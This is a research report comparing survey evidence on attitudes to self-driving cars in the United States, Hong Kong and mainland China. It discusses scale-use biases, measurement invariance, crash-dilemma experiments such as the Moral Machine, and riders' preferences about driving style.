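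The reference-group effect is a legitimate part of some survey answers about self-driving cars and distorts others. TÜV Rheinland asked whether driverless cars would make the roads safer, and drivers would naturally compare them with the human drivers around them. If Chinese drivers think less of their fellow motorists, "safer" is a sensible answer. But when a researcher asks people how much risk they are willing to take, or how much they put their family first, each person judges "a lot" by the people around them.

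One remedy is to ask about concrete choices, such as whether you would let a robotaxi drive your child to school tomorrow. Another is the anchoring vignette, developed by King and colleagues. Respondents rate themselves, then use the same scale to rate several fictional people, whose descriptions are the same for every respondent. If two countries' ratings of the same fictional person differ systematically, the difference must come from how they use the scale, and researchers can subtract it.

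The test case was political influence. In 2002 interviewers asked 430 people in two Chinese provinces and 551 in three Mexican ones how much say they had in getting the government to deal with issues that interested them. Mexicans had recently voted out their ruling party, yet the Chinese respondents reported having more say, by 0.67 standard deviations after controls for age, sex and education. The same people also rated the fictional characters. One was Moses, who has no clean drinking water, can't vote, and "suffers in silence". About 40% of the Chinese respondents rated their own influence below his. When the model included the vignette ratings, the result reversed, and the Mexicans had more say by 0.36. The Chinese respondents' cut-off for moving up from the lowest answer, "no say at all", was 1.06 standard deviations lower than the Mexicans'.

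The method assumes that people judge the fictional characters by the same standard they apply to themselves, and that everyone understands each story in the same way. The second assumption failed for the respondents who were puzzled by the 20 km runner.

### How large a shift would explain the polls?

The whole TÜV Rheinland gap, with 34% of American drivers and 63% of Chinese drivers saying "safer", could arise without any difference in opinion. Suppose attitudes to driverless cars follow the same normal distribution in the United States and mainland China, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and drivers say "safer" if their attitude lies above some cut-off c. The share who say so is then 1 − Φ(c), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The survey results would require a cut-off of 0.41 for the Americans and −0.33 for the Chinese drivers, a difference of 0.74 standard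 deviations.

The same calculation works for other gaps from the polls.

| Question | Shares answering yes | Cut-offs | Shift needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will driverless cars make roads safer? (2017) | US 34%, mainland 63% | 0.41, −0.33 | 0.74 |
| Comfortable with driverless taxis? (2019) | US 25%, mainland 55% | 0.67, −0.13 | 0.80 |
| Comfortable with driverless taxis? (2019) | Hong Kong 15%, mainland 55% | 1.04, −0.13 | 1.16 |
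| Is the technology safe? (2022) | Hong Kong 48.8%, Shenzhen 93.5% | 0.03, −1.51 | 1.54 |

Effect sizes for response styles are based on how often people choose the midpoint, while these shifts concern attitudes, so the two have to be converted before they can be compared. The Taipei students chose the midpoint on 26% of questions and the Americans on 21%, a difference of about six percentage points before rounding. Even if all the extra midpoint answers would otherwise have been "yes", the share saying yes would fall by only six points, which is a shift of about 0.15 near the middle of the curve. For the students in Vancouver, the shift is about 0.1. Both are far too small to explain the gap. Choosing the midpoint also lowers the share of Chinese respondents who say "safer", so correcting for it would widen the gap.

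The cut-off that King and colleagues measured, however, shifted by 1.06, which is more than the 0.74 or 0.80 needed to explain the gap between Americans and mainland Chinese. The shift is also in the right direction, since the Chinese respondents gave the more favourable answer sooner. It is about two-thirds of the shift needed for Hong Kong and Shenzhen.

The gaps may still be real. People who have never voted out a government may have unusual standards for political influence but ordinary ones for a car's safety. The comparison was also with Mexico, and covered a few provinces. But a sceptic who attributes the Chinese–American gap to different standards is proposing an effect no larger than one researchers have already found in China. A survey could settle the question cheaply by asking respondents in all three places to rate the safety of three fictional robotaxi services with stated crash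 records, before or after rating real robotaxis. King and colleagues found that two or three well-chosen vignettes provide most of the benefit.

### Measurement invariance

Researchers can also look for such shifts without vignettes, provided they ask several questions about the same attitude. The usual model for one question is

x = τ + λη + ε

Here x is a person's answer and η (eta) is the underlying attitude, such as trust in self-driving cars, which nobody can observe directly. The loading λ (lambda) is how much the answer rises when trust rises by one unit. The intercept τ (tau) is the expected answer from someone with an average level of trust, as *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* defines it. The last term, ε (epsilon), is everything else that affects the answer.

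Suppose λ is 0.8 in both Hong Kong and Shenzhen, and people in Shenzhen trust the cars 0.5 units more. They also mark everything a little higher, so their τ is larger by 0.4. Their average answer will then be higher by 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.8, and only half of that difference comes from trust. Measurement invariance is the condition that τ and λ are the same in every group, so that a difference in answers reflects a difference in η.

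Analysts test for it by fitting the model to all the groups at once and adding restrictions step by step.

| Step | What must be equal | What researchers may then compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The structure: the same questions belong to the same attitude | Only whether the attitude hangs together in the same way |
| Metric | Also the loadings λ | Relationships, such as whether trust predicts willingness to ride more strongly in one place |
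| Scalar | Also the intercepts τ | Average levels, such as whether Shenzhen trusts the cars more than Hong Kong |

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains the middle row. With equal loadings, one extra unit of the attitude means the same in each group, so covariances and regression slopes are comparable. The starting points may still differ, so a claim that one country trusts self-driving cars more than another needs all three steps.

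This test needs more than one question, because the model can't separate τ from η with only one answer per person. It therefore can't be used on Pew's comfort question or TÜV Rheinland's question about safer roads. Kennedys asked respondents about owning a driverless car, riding in a driverless taxi and driving among driverless vehicles, and anyone with the individual answers could treat those questions as one scale and test it.

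At each step, analysts check how much worse the model fits, often with the comparative fit index (CFI), on which 1 is a near-perfect fit. A common rule is to accept a restriction if the CFI falls by less than 0.01. Surveys about new technology don't always pass, even when the countries are in the same region. In *Cross-Analysis of mHealth Social Acceptance Among Youth*, a study of young people's views of health apps in Japan and China, the structure was the same in both countries, but the loadings differed significantly on a chi-square test, although another fit index barely changed.

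Methodologists disagree about what a failed invariance test proves. Welzel and colleagues (2021), in *Non invariance an overstated problem with misconceived causes*, argue that scales with a top and a bottom fail for arithmetical reasons when the groups' averages lie far apart. If nearly everyone in one city ticks the highest boxes, the answers have little room left to rise with trust, so the loadings, which measure how closely answers track trust, shrink even if both cities understand the question identically. This could easily happen in Shenzhen, where 93.5% of respondents said the technology is safe. Meuleman, Żółtak and colleagues, in *Why Measurement Invariance is Important in Comparative Research*, reply that several of Welzel's key arguments are conceptually and statistically wrong. *The Mismeasure of Culture* (2025) objects to the tests on different grounds, arguing that they grew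 out of concerns about fairness when institutions select individuals and that their assumptions seldom matter for comparing whole societies.

Critics are right that a failed invariance test doesn't show that a comparison is false. A plausible explanation is that many answers bunch at the top of the scale, which can cause a failure even when the comparison is sound. But the researcher still can't tell how much of the gap is real. The best way forward is then to find outside evidence, such as ride counts, as Kusano and Jami did with national income.

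### Self-driving car scales that researchers have tested

Tolbert and Nojoumian's survey is a good model of how to check whether answers are comparable, although it covers only the United States among this report's three places. They built five scales from 57 questions. Respondents rated, for example, how far they would trust a self-driving car to get through crowded pedestrian areas, or to brake and change lanes on the highway. Their 2025 conference paper, *Cross-Cultural Expectations From Self-Driving Cars*, compared the survey's three countries without testing for invariance. The 2026 article added the tests, with these CFI values.

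| Scale | Same structure | Same loadings | Same loadings and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in AI generally | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| Trust in the car's handling of highway tasks | 1.000 | 0.999 | 1.000 |
| How assertively the car should drive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| How assertively respondents drive | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.994 |
| How cautiously respondents drive | 1.000 | 0.977 | 0.986 |

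(For answers in ordered categories, thresholds take the place of τ. They are the points at which a person moves from one box to the next, like the cut-offs in the worked example.)

Four scales passed. The scale for cautious driving failed at the loadings step, where fit fell by 0.023. The researchers freed one question's loading at a time and traced the problem to a question about signalling lane changes at night. When they let that loading differ between countries, fit returned to 1.000. They kept the scale and reported the exception.

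The scale for highway tasks had passed, so its averages could be compared with some confidence. Panamanians averaged 0.41, Germans 0.58 and Americans 0.62, and Panamanians' trust was still lower after controls for age, sex and education. No two countries differed significantly in general trust in AI.

There are good reasons to be cautious about these results. The sample included only 41 Panamanians, and a group that small can hide a real difference in how people use a scale. Tolbert and Nojoumian mention a stricter limit of 0.005 for small, unequal groups, and the scale for respondents' own assertiveness would fail it at the last step, where the fall was 0.006. They also chose the questions for each scale using the same 157 people they tested it on, dropping ten of the 16 questions about driving tasks. Native speakers reviewed the machine translations into German and Spanish, but nobody translated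 them back. The researchers acknowledge that invariance tests can't show that two translations mean the same thing. They did publish enough detail for readers to see these weaknesses, and CityUHK published less about its figure of 93.5%.

Chien and colleagues validated a scale of trust in automation with American, German, Taiwanese and Turkish respondents, according to Tolbert and Nojoumian. This is a closer precedent for comparing the three places.

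### Mediation, and why nobody can randomise a region

Once researchers have a reliable estimate of the gap between places, they usually want to know whether culture explains it. The standard tool is mediation analysis, which splits the gap into a part attributed to a measured trait, such as collectivism, and a remainder.

Suppose mainland respondents score 0.5 points higher than Americans on collectivism, and that among people in the same place, each extra point of collectivism is associated with 0.4 points more trust in self-driving cars. If the whole gap in trust is 0.8 points, collectivism accounts for 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 points, or a quarter of it, leaving 0.6 unaccounted for. The reference-group effect can distort this calculation. If people rate their own collectivism against their neighbours, the measured difference in collectivism will be too small, and the researcher will underestimate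 how much culture contributes to the gap in trust.

*Cultural Differences in Response Styles* tested whether students from East Asian homes gave more mixed answers because they were more at ease with contradiction, which psychologists call dialectical thinking. The researchers measured this with statements such as "When I hear two sides of an argument, I often agree with both". Once the analysis included dialectical thinking, family background no longer significantly predicted mixed answers. The researchers then estimated the indirect link between family background and mixed answers through dialectical thinking. To check whether it could be due to chance, they recalculated it in 5,000 samples drawn with replacement from their data. The estimate was 0.05, with a 95% interval from 0.01 to 0.12.

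Answering habits might instead have produced the scores for dialectical thinking. The team replied that both groups averaged close to the midpoint of that scale, so a preference for the middle couldn't have raised their scores. This is mostly right. The students from European homes averaged 3.87 on a scale whose midpoint is 4, so a preference for the middle could have lifted their East Asian classmates from a similar score to about 4, but not to the 4.11 they reached. The objection is still hard to dismiss completely because all the data came from one questionnaire on one occasion, as in most mediation studies.

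The method can't turn a comparison of regions into an experiment, because researchers can't randomly assign people to grow up in Shenzhen or Phoenix. People in the two cities differ in much besides their values. If any of those other differences affects both collectivism and trust in the cars, researchers who rely on the product a × b will attribute to collectivism an effect that something else caused. They can also measure other possible causes, such as confidence in government or past rides, and check whether collectivism still matters after accounting for them, but they can't account for causes they didn't think to measure.

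Researchers can randomise the scene that each person judges. Suppose half the respondents in each city read about a car that protects its passenger and half about a car that protects a pedestrian. Within one city, the difference between the two average ratings is (τ + λη₁) − (τ + λη₂) = λ(η₁ − η₂). A local habit of marking everything high raises the intercept τ, which cancels out, so comparing the size of this difference between cities requires equal loadings (λ) but not equal intercepts. The comparison can still go wrong if the loadings differ, or if one city's ratings are already so close to the top of the scale that they have little room to rise.

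## Do people in the three places want the car to choose differently when a death is unavoidable?

Americans and mainland Chinese both tend to want a self-driving car to save the larger or the younger group in an unavoidable crash, but they differ in how strongly they want this. There is no good evidence that people in the three places disagree about whether the car should protect its passenger or a pedestrian. In the one experiment that covered all three, people's ratings depended on where they lived but not detectably on whom the car saved. The often repeated claim that Chinese people would rather hit pedestrians probably comes from misreading a chart.

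### The crash dilemma

Philosophers have argued for decades about a runaway trolley that will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards one. In *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016) applied this problem to how self-driving cars should be programmed. A self-driving car is about to hit someone on the road and can avoid them only by swerving into something that will kill its passenger. A passenger-protective car stays on course, while a pedestrian-protective car swerves.

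The three researchers ran six studies on Mechanical Turk, an Amazon website where people do small paid tasks. Participants rated how the cars should behave on a scale from 0 (protect the passenger at all costs) to 100 (minimise the number of deaths), and the median answer was 85. But only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian.

Three-quarters of Bonnefon and colleagues' participants thought that cars should minimise the number of victims, but far fewer wanted to buy such a car. Support for minimising victims also fell somewhat when participants imagined a relative on board. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox*, a study of British and Japanese attitudes, summarises these findings.

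People's answers to a crash dilemma therefore depend on how many people are on each side, and on whether they are judging the car or deciding whether to buy it. If a researcher changes either of these between countries, people in those countries will seem to disagree.

### Kim and Wang's experiment in all three places

In *Regional differences in public perceptions of autonomous vehicles facing moral dilemmas*, Kim and Wang (2024) presented 1,500 adults from the United States, Hong Kong and mainland China with an online dilemma between saving one passenger and saving one pedestrian. Its four versions varied whether the decision protected the passenger or the pedestrian, and whether the driver in the autonomous vehicle or the vehicle itself made it. Kim and Wang measured how ethical participants found the decision, their attitude to autonomous vehicles, their intention to buy one, and how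 intelligent and safe they thought the vehicle was.

Neither the outcome nor the decision-maker had a significant effect on any of the five measures. Region affected them, possibly because levels of collectivism differ among the three places. Kim and Wang's abstract doesn't give the direction or size of the regional differences, so it doesn't show how the three places rank or whether mainlanders were the most favourable, as the polls might suggest.

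The data are probably older than the publication date suggests. The catalogue entry for *Regional differences in public perceptions of autonomous vehicles facing moral dilemmas* lists a Hong Kong government research grant for a project that ran from September 2020 to November 2022. If Kim and Wang collected their data in that period, very few participants anywhere had seen a robotaxi. The project's title describes a comparison of Hong Kong "with Collectivist and Individualist Cultures", so the researchers set out to test collectivism as an explanation. They are therefore less likely to have found it by searching through many variables after the fact.

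The null result for the outcome is stronger evidence that any effect is small if each person read all four versions of the dilemma than if each read only one. Participants "were exposed to four variations of a dilemma", which could mean either. At the 5% significance level, a study has about an 80% chance of detecting an effect 2.8 times its standard error. With 500 people in each place reading one version each, 125 people from each place read each version, so 750 people in total read about a saved passenger and 750 about a saved pedestrian. The standard error of the difference is then √(2/750) = 0.052 standard deviations, and the smallest effect the study would detect 80% of the time is about 0.14 standard deviations. The table repeats the calculation for other comparisons. Its last column assumes that one person's ratings of two versions correlate at 0.5.

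| Smallest detectable effect, in standard deviations | Each person read one version | Each person read all four |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger saved or pedestrian saved, all places together | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| One place compared with another, all versions together | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| Whether two places react differently to who is saved | 0.35 | 0.13 |

Even with the weaker design, Kim and Wang would probably have detected an effect of 0.14 if there had been one. An effect of that size is about a fifth of the shift needed to explain the gap between American and Chinese drivers on road safety in 2017. Averaged over the three places, people's opinion of the car depended little on whom it saved.

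The average could still hide a disagreement between the three places. Suppose people on the mainland rated the passenger-protective car 0.3 standard deviations higher than the pedestrian-protective one, Americans rated it 0.3 lower, and people in Hong Kong were indifferent. The three effects would average to zero. Only the comparison in the last row of the table, called an interaction, would reveal the disagreement. Kim and Wang don't mention an interaction in the abstract, and if each person read one version, they could easily have missed one smaller than about a third of a standard deviation.

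The regional differences in the paper's abstract don't show whether people in the three places want the car to choose differently. If people in one place gave higher ratings than people in another across all four versions, they found the car's decisions more acceptable whoever died. They might simply like self-driving cars more, as mainlanders do in the polls, or they might tend to rate things highly. Comparing two versions within one place avoids that problem, so the null result for the outcome is more reliable than the result for region.

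#### What collectivism would predict

When a car must sacrifice either one passenger or one pedestrian, neither choice saves more lives, and collectivism doesn't clearly predict which one people will favour. One could argue that people who put the group first should accept the passenger's death, because the passenger chose to ride in the car and so brought the danger to the street. But in Hofstede's account, collectivists are loyal to a particular group, above all the family, and a passenger is much more likely than a pedestrian to be family. On that reading, collectivists should favour the passenger.

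Kim and Wang's collectivism result concerns the regional differences in all five measures, including safety and the intention to buy, so it is better evidence about general attitudes to the cars than about whom people want saved. It also has the limits of a mediation analysis.

#### Does it matter whether a human or the car decides?

In nine studies covering driving, medicine, law and the military, Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray found that people disliked leaving moral decisions to machines, partly because they thought machines couldn't fully think or feel (*People are averse to machines making moral decisions*, 2018). Kim and Wang's null result seems to contradict this finding.

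The difference may lie in the comparison. The human in Kim and Wang's vignettes was a driver inside an autonomous vehicle, so every participant read about a self-driving car, and the only thing that changed was who made the last decision. Someone who distrusts the technology has reason to mark down both versions. Bigman and Gray set a machine against a human more starkly. Their participants were also judging whether a machine should have the power to decide at all, and a person can object to that and still find a particular decision no worse for having come from software. (Whom people blame after a real crash is a further question.)

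A study would need a third version, with a human driving an ordinary car, to settle this. If people in all three places rated that driver's decision higher than the decision in either of the other versions, then the aversion is to autonomous vehicles themselves, and it hardly matters who or what makes the decision inside one.

### The Moral Machine

The largest source of data on crash dilemmas is the Moral Machine, a website that researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) opened in June 2016. In *The Moral Machine experiment*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by visitors in 233 countries and territories. In a typical dilemma, a self-driving car's brakes fail. If it stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it hits a barrier and kills its passengers, a man, a woman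 and a boy. Visitors click on the outcome they find preferable.

Dilemmas come in sessions of 13. One is entirely random, and two are devoted to each of six contrasts:

- humans or pets
- more lives or fewer
- women or men
- young or old
- fit or unfit
- high or low social status

The software also randomises whether the car has to swerve to save a given group, whether the people in danger are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. There are about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a visitor almost never sees the same one twice.

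From these answers, Awad and colleagues calculated how much more likely people were to spare one kind of character than the other in each contrast, averaged over everything else in the scene. Worldwide, the probability of being spared was 0.49 higher for the young than for the old. Because visitors had to choose one group or the other, this means they spared the younger group about 75% of the time. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

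#### The United States and mainland China

*Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients* (Ng and Kasneci, 2026) uses country scores from the Moral Machine's website to test whether language models adapt to local norms. The scores are rescaled so that, among 117 countries, the one with the weakest preference gets 0 and the one with the strongest gets 1.

| Preference for sparing ... | United States | Mainland China |
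|---|---|---|
| the larger group | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| the younger group | 0.63 | 0.10 |
| people of higher status | 0.52 | 0.43 |

As Ng and Kasneci point out, all 117 countries favour the larger group, the young and the higher-status characters. Even Japan, which scores 0.00 on sparing the larger group, favours it. The countries differ only in how strong these preferences are, so a score of 0.10 doesn't mean that Chinese visitors saved the young 10% of the time, or that they preferred to save the old.

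The difference seems fairly modest in raw terms. Awad and colleagues plotted 87 countries' raw values for sparing the larger group, and most lie between about 0.4 and 0.6. If the whole range is around 0.25 wide, the gap of 0.47 between the United States and China on the rescaled score is about 0.12 in raw terms. Americans would then save the larger group in about six more dilemmas out of every hundred than Chinese visitors would. If the range were twice as wide, the difference would be about twelve. The gap for age is a little larger, and the gap for status is tiny.

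Consistent with this pattern, people in the more individualist of those 87 countries were more inclined to save the larger group and to save the young, with rank correlations between 0.4 and 0.5. Awad and colleagues suggest that individualist cultures emphasise the distinct value of each person, which favours saving more people, while collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older members of the community. They used Hofstede's older country scores, which put the United States and mainland China much further apart than the 2023 revision does. The Moral Machine data are public, so anyone could check whether the correlations hold with the new scores.

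The answers varied with economic conditions and the rule of law as well as with culture. Visitors from richer countries and countries with a stronger rule of law were less forgiving of pedestrians who cross illegally, with correlations of about 0.3. Visitors from more unequal countries made a bigger distinction between executives and homeless people.

#### Hong Kong

Awad and colleagues grouped the 130 countries and territories with at least 100 respondents into three clusters, based on how similar their nine preferences were, and named the clusters Western, Eastern and Southern. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* (Vida, Damken and Lauscher, 2024) lists the United States in the Western cluster and Hong Kong, mainland China, Macau and Taiwan in the Eastern one.

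This is weak evidence that shared heritage matters more than institutions. Singapore resembles Hong Kong in having a mostly ethnic Chinese population, common-law courts and a British colonial past, yet it is in the Western cluster. The Eastern cluster is also broad, including India, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, so two places can belong to it without being especially close to each other. Hong Kong's membership means that its answers were closer overall to this cluster than to the other two, but it doesn't show how Hong Kong compares on any single preference.

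#### Who played the game

Visitors chose to play, and most who filled in the optional survey were men in their twenties and thirties who had been to college. Awad and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that the sample at least resembles the people likely to adopt self-driving cars first. *A Study of Common Principles for Decision-Making in Moral Dilemmas* cites Etienne's argument that the platform doesn't represent the general view of society.

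Samples from the three places may also be skewed in different ways. The site was only in English until the team added nine languages, including Chinese, between November 2016 and March 2017, so the earliest players in mainland China and Hong Kong had to read English or rely on the pictures. However, the clusters were essentially the same among people who never opened the written descriptions. The site also located visitors by their internet address, so mainlanders who used a virtual private network to get around the country's internet controls would be counted wherever the network's server was, which could well be Hong Kong or the United States. This would make the three places look more alike than they are, by an unknown amount.

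### Do the Chinese want the car to save its passengers?

In the Moral Machine experiment, Awad and colleagues found a weak preference for sparing pedestrians over passengers, and wrote that all three clusters of countries seem to share it to the same extent. Two other accounts contradict this finding and each other. South China Morning Post's *Chinese prefer killing pedestrians over passengers when autonomous cars fail* reported in 2018 that Chinese users would probably choose to hit pedestrians rather than endanger passengers. *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* attributes a stronger preference for saving pedestrians to the Eastern cluster, which includes China.

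Part of the contradiction disappears when clusters and countries are considered separately. The newspaper relied on an article in MIT Technology Review. *Global Survey Reveals Who We'd Prefer to Sacrifice* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) describes that article's country chart, on which China was furthest towards sparing passengers, by a wide margin, and Japan was furthest towards sparing pedestrians. Both countries are in the Eastern cluster, so the cluster's average combines the two extremes and describes neither country.

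The other part comes from what "towards passengers" means. The Moral Machine results site shows each country's profile relative to the world average, and the chart in MIT Technology Review very probably used the same kind of relative score. If the worldwide difference in favour of pedestrians were 0.10 and a country's were 0.06, visitors from that country would still save the pedestrians in 53 of every 100 such dilemmas, but a relative chart would put the country on the passenger side. This would also explain why the United States is mildly on the passenger side of the chart even though participants overall preferred to save pedestrians.

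The safest reading is that mainland visitors favoured pedestrians less than visitors from any other country did. They may even have favoured passengers outright, as the headline says, because the world average is so close to even that a country well below it could do so. The chart can't confirm this because it shows only relative preferences.

This result is too uncertain to support a strong conclusion in either direction. Awad and colleagues reweighted their American figures to match census data on sex, age, income and education, to test how much the skewed sample had affected them. Eight of the nine preferences kept their direction and rank, but the preference between sparing passengers and sparing pedestrians did not. Since an ordinary correction changed this result in the United States, which has the best data for making one, a similar correction could easily change the mainland result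 too.

The countries' positions also fit badly with any simple cultural explanation. Taiwan and the United States were both on the mild side of the chart, with France and Estonia, while South Korea and Singapore were on the pedestrian side with Japan and most of western Europe. If collectivism or Confucian heritage drove this preference, the countries should have grouped differently.

In *Exploring moral algorithm preferences in autonomous vehicle dilemmas*, Sui (2023) surveyed 460 people in China online, 237 women and 223 men aged 18 to 70. This mainland sample had a much smaller share of men than the Moral Machine's visitors. Sui adapted a set of trolley dilemmas by the psychologist Joshua Greene, asking for yes-or-no choices and ratings on Likert scales. But Sui surveyed only one country and used different questions from those of Bonnefon and colleagues or the Moral Machine. Finding out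 whether Chinese respondents are unusual would require giving the same questionnaire to people in the United States and Hong Kong.

### Passenger, pedestrian or onlooker

Visitors to the Moral Machine view the scene from above and answer "What should the self-driving car do?" People answer differently when they imagine sitting in the car.

*Understanding Passenger Acceptance of Autonomous Vehicles* (Ng, 2023), a study from Hong Kong Baptist University, put participants in the passenger's place and offered them a car that protected the passenger, one that protected the pedestrians and one that chose at random. With one pedestrian in danger, participants preferred the car that protected the passenger. With several in danger, they showed no preference among the three cars in most conditions. They mostly lacked the strong preference for saving the larger group that onlookers showed on the Moral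 Machine.

Ng's first result also seems to differ from that of Kim and Wang, who found that the outcome had no significant effect when there was one life on each side. The most likely reason is that the passenger in Kim and Wang's vignettes was someone other than the participant. Ng compared algorithms, so the study provides some evidence about how passengers think but little about whether Hong Kong differs from other places.

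In *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, people's willingness to protect themselves likewise depended on whether they took the passenger's or the pedestrian's perspective. The article also describes a virtual reality experiment by Kallioinen and colleagues, in which participants experienced the accident in the first person. Those in the car were less willing to have it drive off a cliff than those who saw the scene as pedestrians. But in the first of Kallioinen and colleagues' studies, the two groups disagreed only in a scenario where the passenger seemed likely to be seriously harmed.

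People in the three places may answer a dilemma differently because they picture themselves in different positions. Most Americans travel by car, while most people in Hong Kong use public transport and walk at both ends of the journey. A Hong Kong respondent might therefore imagine being the pedestrian and an American might imagine being in the car, so their answers could differ even if they held identical views about self-interest. Researchers can rule this out by randomly assigning people in each place to imagine being the passenger, the pedestrian or a bystander. None of the comparisons between the three places seems to have done so.

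The Moral Machine also forces people to choose, with no button for "I don't mind" or "nobody should decide this". People without a preference still have to pick a side, and their answers may partly explain small leanings such as the one between passengers and pedestrians. Ng's participants could show indifference, and mostly did when several pedestrians were at risk. A project at Hong Kong Baptist University is designed to measure how many Hong Kong citizens avoid choosing altogether in four settings, including autonomous driving. Its experiments will be part of a probability-based online survey, which should represent the city much better than volunteers on a website can.

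### Everyday risk in place of certain death

In the dilemmas so far, it is certain who will die, but real cars deal in small probabilities. When a car passes a cyclist and there is a truck in the next lane, it has to decide how much room to leave on each side, and it makes decisions like this thousands of times a day.

Krügel and Uhl (*The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, 2025) gave this kind of problem to nearly 11,000 people in eight culturally diverse countries. Participants moved a self-driving car within its lane, which shifted risk from one road user to another.

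In an invented example, a car in the middle of the lane has a 2 in a million chance of hitting the cyclist and the same chance of hitting the truck. Moving towards the truck changes these chances to 1 in a million for the cyclist and 4 in a million for the truck. The total accident risk rises from 4 to 5 in a million, but if hitting a cyclist is ten times as bad as scraping a truck, the expected harm falls from 22 units to 14. Someone who only wants to minimise accidents would keep the car in the middle, while someone who weighs the severity of each accident would move it towards the truck.

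Most people in all eight countries considered the severity of harm as well as its probability, and they balanced the two in very similar ways. They didn't favor cyclists beyond what cyclists' greater vulnerability would justify. Krügel and Uhl conclude that people around the world could agree more easily on how cars should distribute risk than on how they should crash.

Krügel and Uhl's result is compatible with the Moral Machine's. Awad and colleagues used choices designed to separate the effects of age, status and number, and found that countries share the same preferences but hold them with different strength. Krügel and Uhl left out personal characteristics like age and status, on which the Moral Machine's countries differ, and kept the probability and severity of a collision, which are closer to what a car's software can estimate. Awad and colleagues call it technologically unrealistic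 that their imaginary car recognised every character with complete certainty.

How a car would choose in a crash may also matter less to buyers than the research on dilemmas suggests. *Hands Off the Wheel, Hands Off the Choice* (Woojae Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) reports a choice experiment in which 1,032 South Koreans picked between hypothetical cars whose features varied. Measurable safety and clear institutional responsibility for accidents mattered more than the ethical logic the car followed. Men, city dwellers and people on lower incomes were more likely to prefer cars that protect the driver and leave the liability with institutions. The same method could easily be used in the three places, where it would show whether the crash dilemma has any influence on what Americans, Hongkongers and mainland Chinese would buy.

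## Do riders want different driving styles and in-car displays?

In polls, people's willingness to ride in a self-driving car differs widely across the three places. The few studies of what people want inside the car have found smaller and less consistent differences. Mainland riders want the car to say why it has stopped and an obvious way to get help, and most Americans want to be able to take control if something goes wrong. The clearest national difference comes from an online experiment on overtaking, in which Chinese drivers accepted whatever the car did.

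Nearly all of this evidence comes from ratings or interviews. Only two of the studies, both in driving simulators, also recorded what people did, and neither compared any of the three places with another. There seem to be no published studies of robotaxi passengers in Hong Kong, where the cars are still in trials.

### How boldly should the car drive?

In *Cross-cultural differences in the acceptance of decisions of automated vehicles* (2021), Edelmann, Stümper and Petzoldt asked people in China, Germany, Japan and the United States to rate four decisions by an automated vehicle, each described in a short text. The car either overtook or stayed in its lane, and its decision hindered another driver either a lot or a little.

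Americans and Germans rejected decisions that greatly hindered someone else but preferred the car to overtake when the hindrance was small. Japanese participants also rejected decisions that hindered others. Chinese drivers rated all four scenarios highly, with no significant differences among them.

Chinese drivers may really be more tolerant. If people often pull out in front of you, a car that does the same may seem normal. Response style is another possible explanation, but a preference for the middle of the scale doesn't fit, because it would have made the Chinese ratings moderate. A habit of agreeing would make them high, but it could hide a real dislike of hindering others only if it pushed the ratings so close to the top of the scale that they had no room to differ.

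Edelmann and colleagues recorded only ratings, so their experiment can't settle the question. Asking each person to rank the four decisions would come closer, because people who tend to agree with everything would still have to put the decisions in order. Researchers could also add a decision that nearly everyone should reject, such as driving through a red light at a busy crossing, and see whether Chinese ratings fell.

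A general "East Asian" attitude can't explain the result, since the Chinese and Japanese answers were so different.

#### What mainland riders say about real rides

Interviews suggest that mainland passengers care about how the car drives. In October and November 2025, for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxis*, Deng and He (2026) spoke to 18 people who had ridden in a robotaxi in roughly the previous six months. Eight had used one in Wuhan, five in Chongqing and the rest in Shenzhen, Guangzhou, Shanghai or Dongguan. Sixteen had used Apollo Go. Some had taken a single ride and one had taken more than 100. The two researchers also took 22 rides themselves and kept diaries.

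The most common complaint about the driving was that the cars were too timid. One passenger said other drivers dared to cut in front of the car, which then slowed right down. Another said the car kept braking hard when others changed lanes in Wuhan, where drivers often don't yield. A third said the car went about a kilometre further to make a legal U-turn where an ordinary taxi would have turned illegally, and wanted it to bend the rules slightly when it was safe.

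Others liked the caution. One woman preferred a slow robotaxi to the human drivers she had ridden with late at night, who sped and rushed through yellow lights. One man who expected the car to be well behaved was shocked when it suddenly cut in. Chinese participants in Edelmann and colleagues' experiment accepted much the same kind of behaviour, though one man's reaction to a real ride can't disprove that finding.

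These accounts also suggest that the best driving style depends on the surrounding traffic. A car that leaves a large gap ahead gives a smooth ride if other drivers respect the gap, but a jerky one if they keep cutting into it. Riders in Wuhan and Phoenix could therefore want the same smooth ride but need different software to get it.

Several passengers wanted to choose the driving style. They suggested a fast mode for when they were in a hurry, a gentle one for elderly or pregnant passengers, or telling the car what they needed. One woman, who had taken 20 to 30 rides, disagreed. She thought that if she raised the speed and the car then failed to react in time, the accident would be her responsibility, so it was safer not to have the setting. A speed control would therefore require a clear rule about who is liable for an accident after a passenger uses it.

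Drivers elsewhere also lean towards caution. In their three-country survey, Tolbert and Nojoumian found that drivers wanted a self-driving car to be more conservative than they were themselves. However, people with more trust in artificial intelligence were content with a car that drove about as assertively as they did. If that also holds in China, greater trust in the technology could explain some of the mainland preference for bolder driving, though nobody seems to have tested this.

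### Should the car explain what it is doing?

The anthropologist Edward T. Hall distinguished between high-context cultures, where people leave much unsaid and rely on the situation to convey it, and low-context cultures, where they put things into words. Researchers usually class China as high-context and the United States as low-context, so one might expect Americans to want a car that explains what it is doing and Chinese riders to prefer one that explains less.

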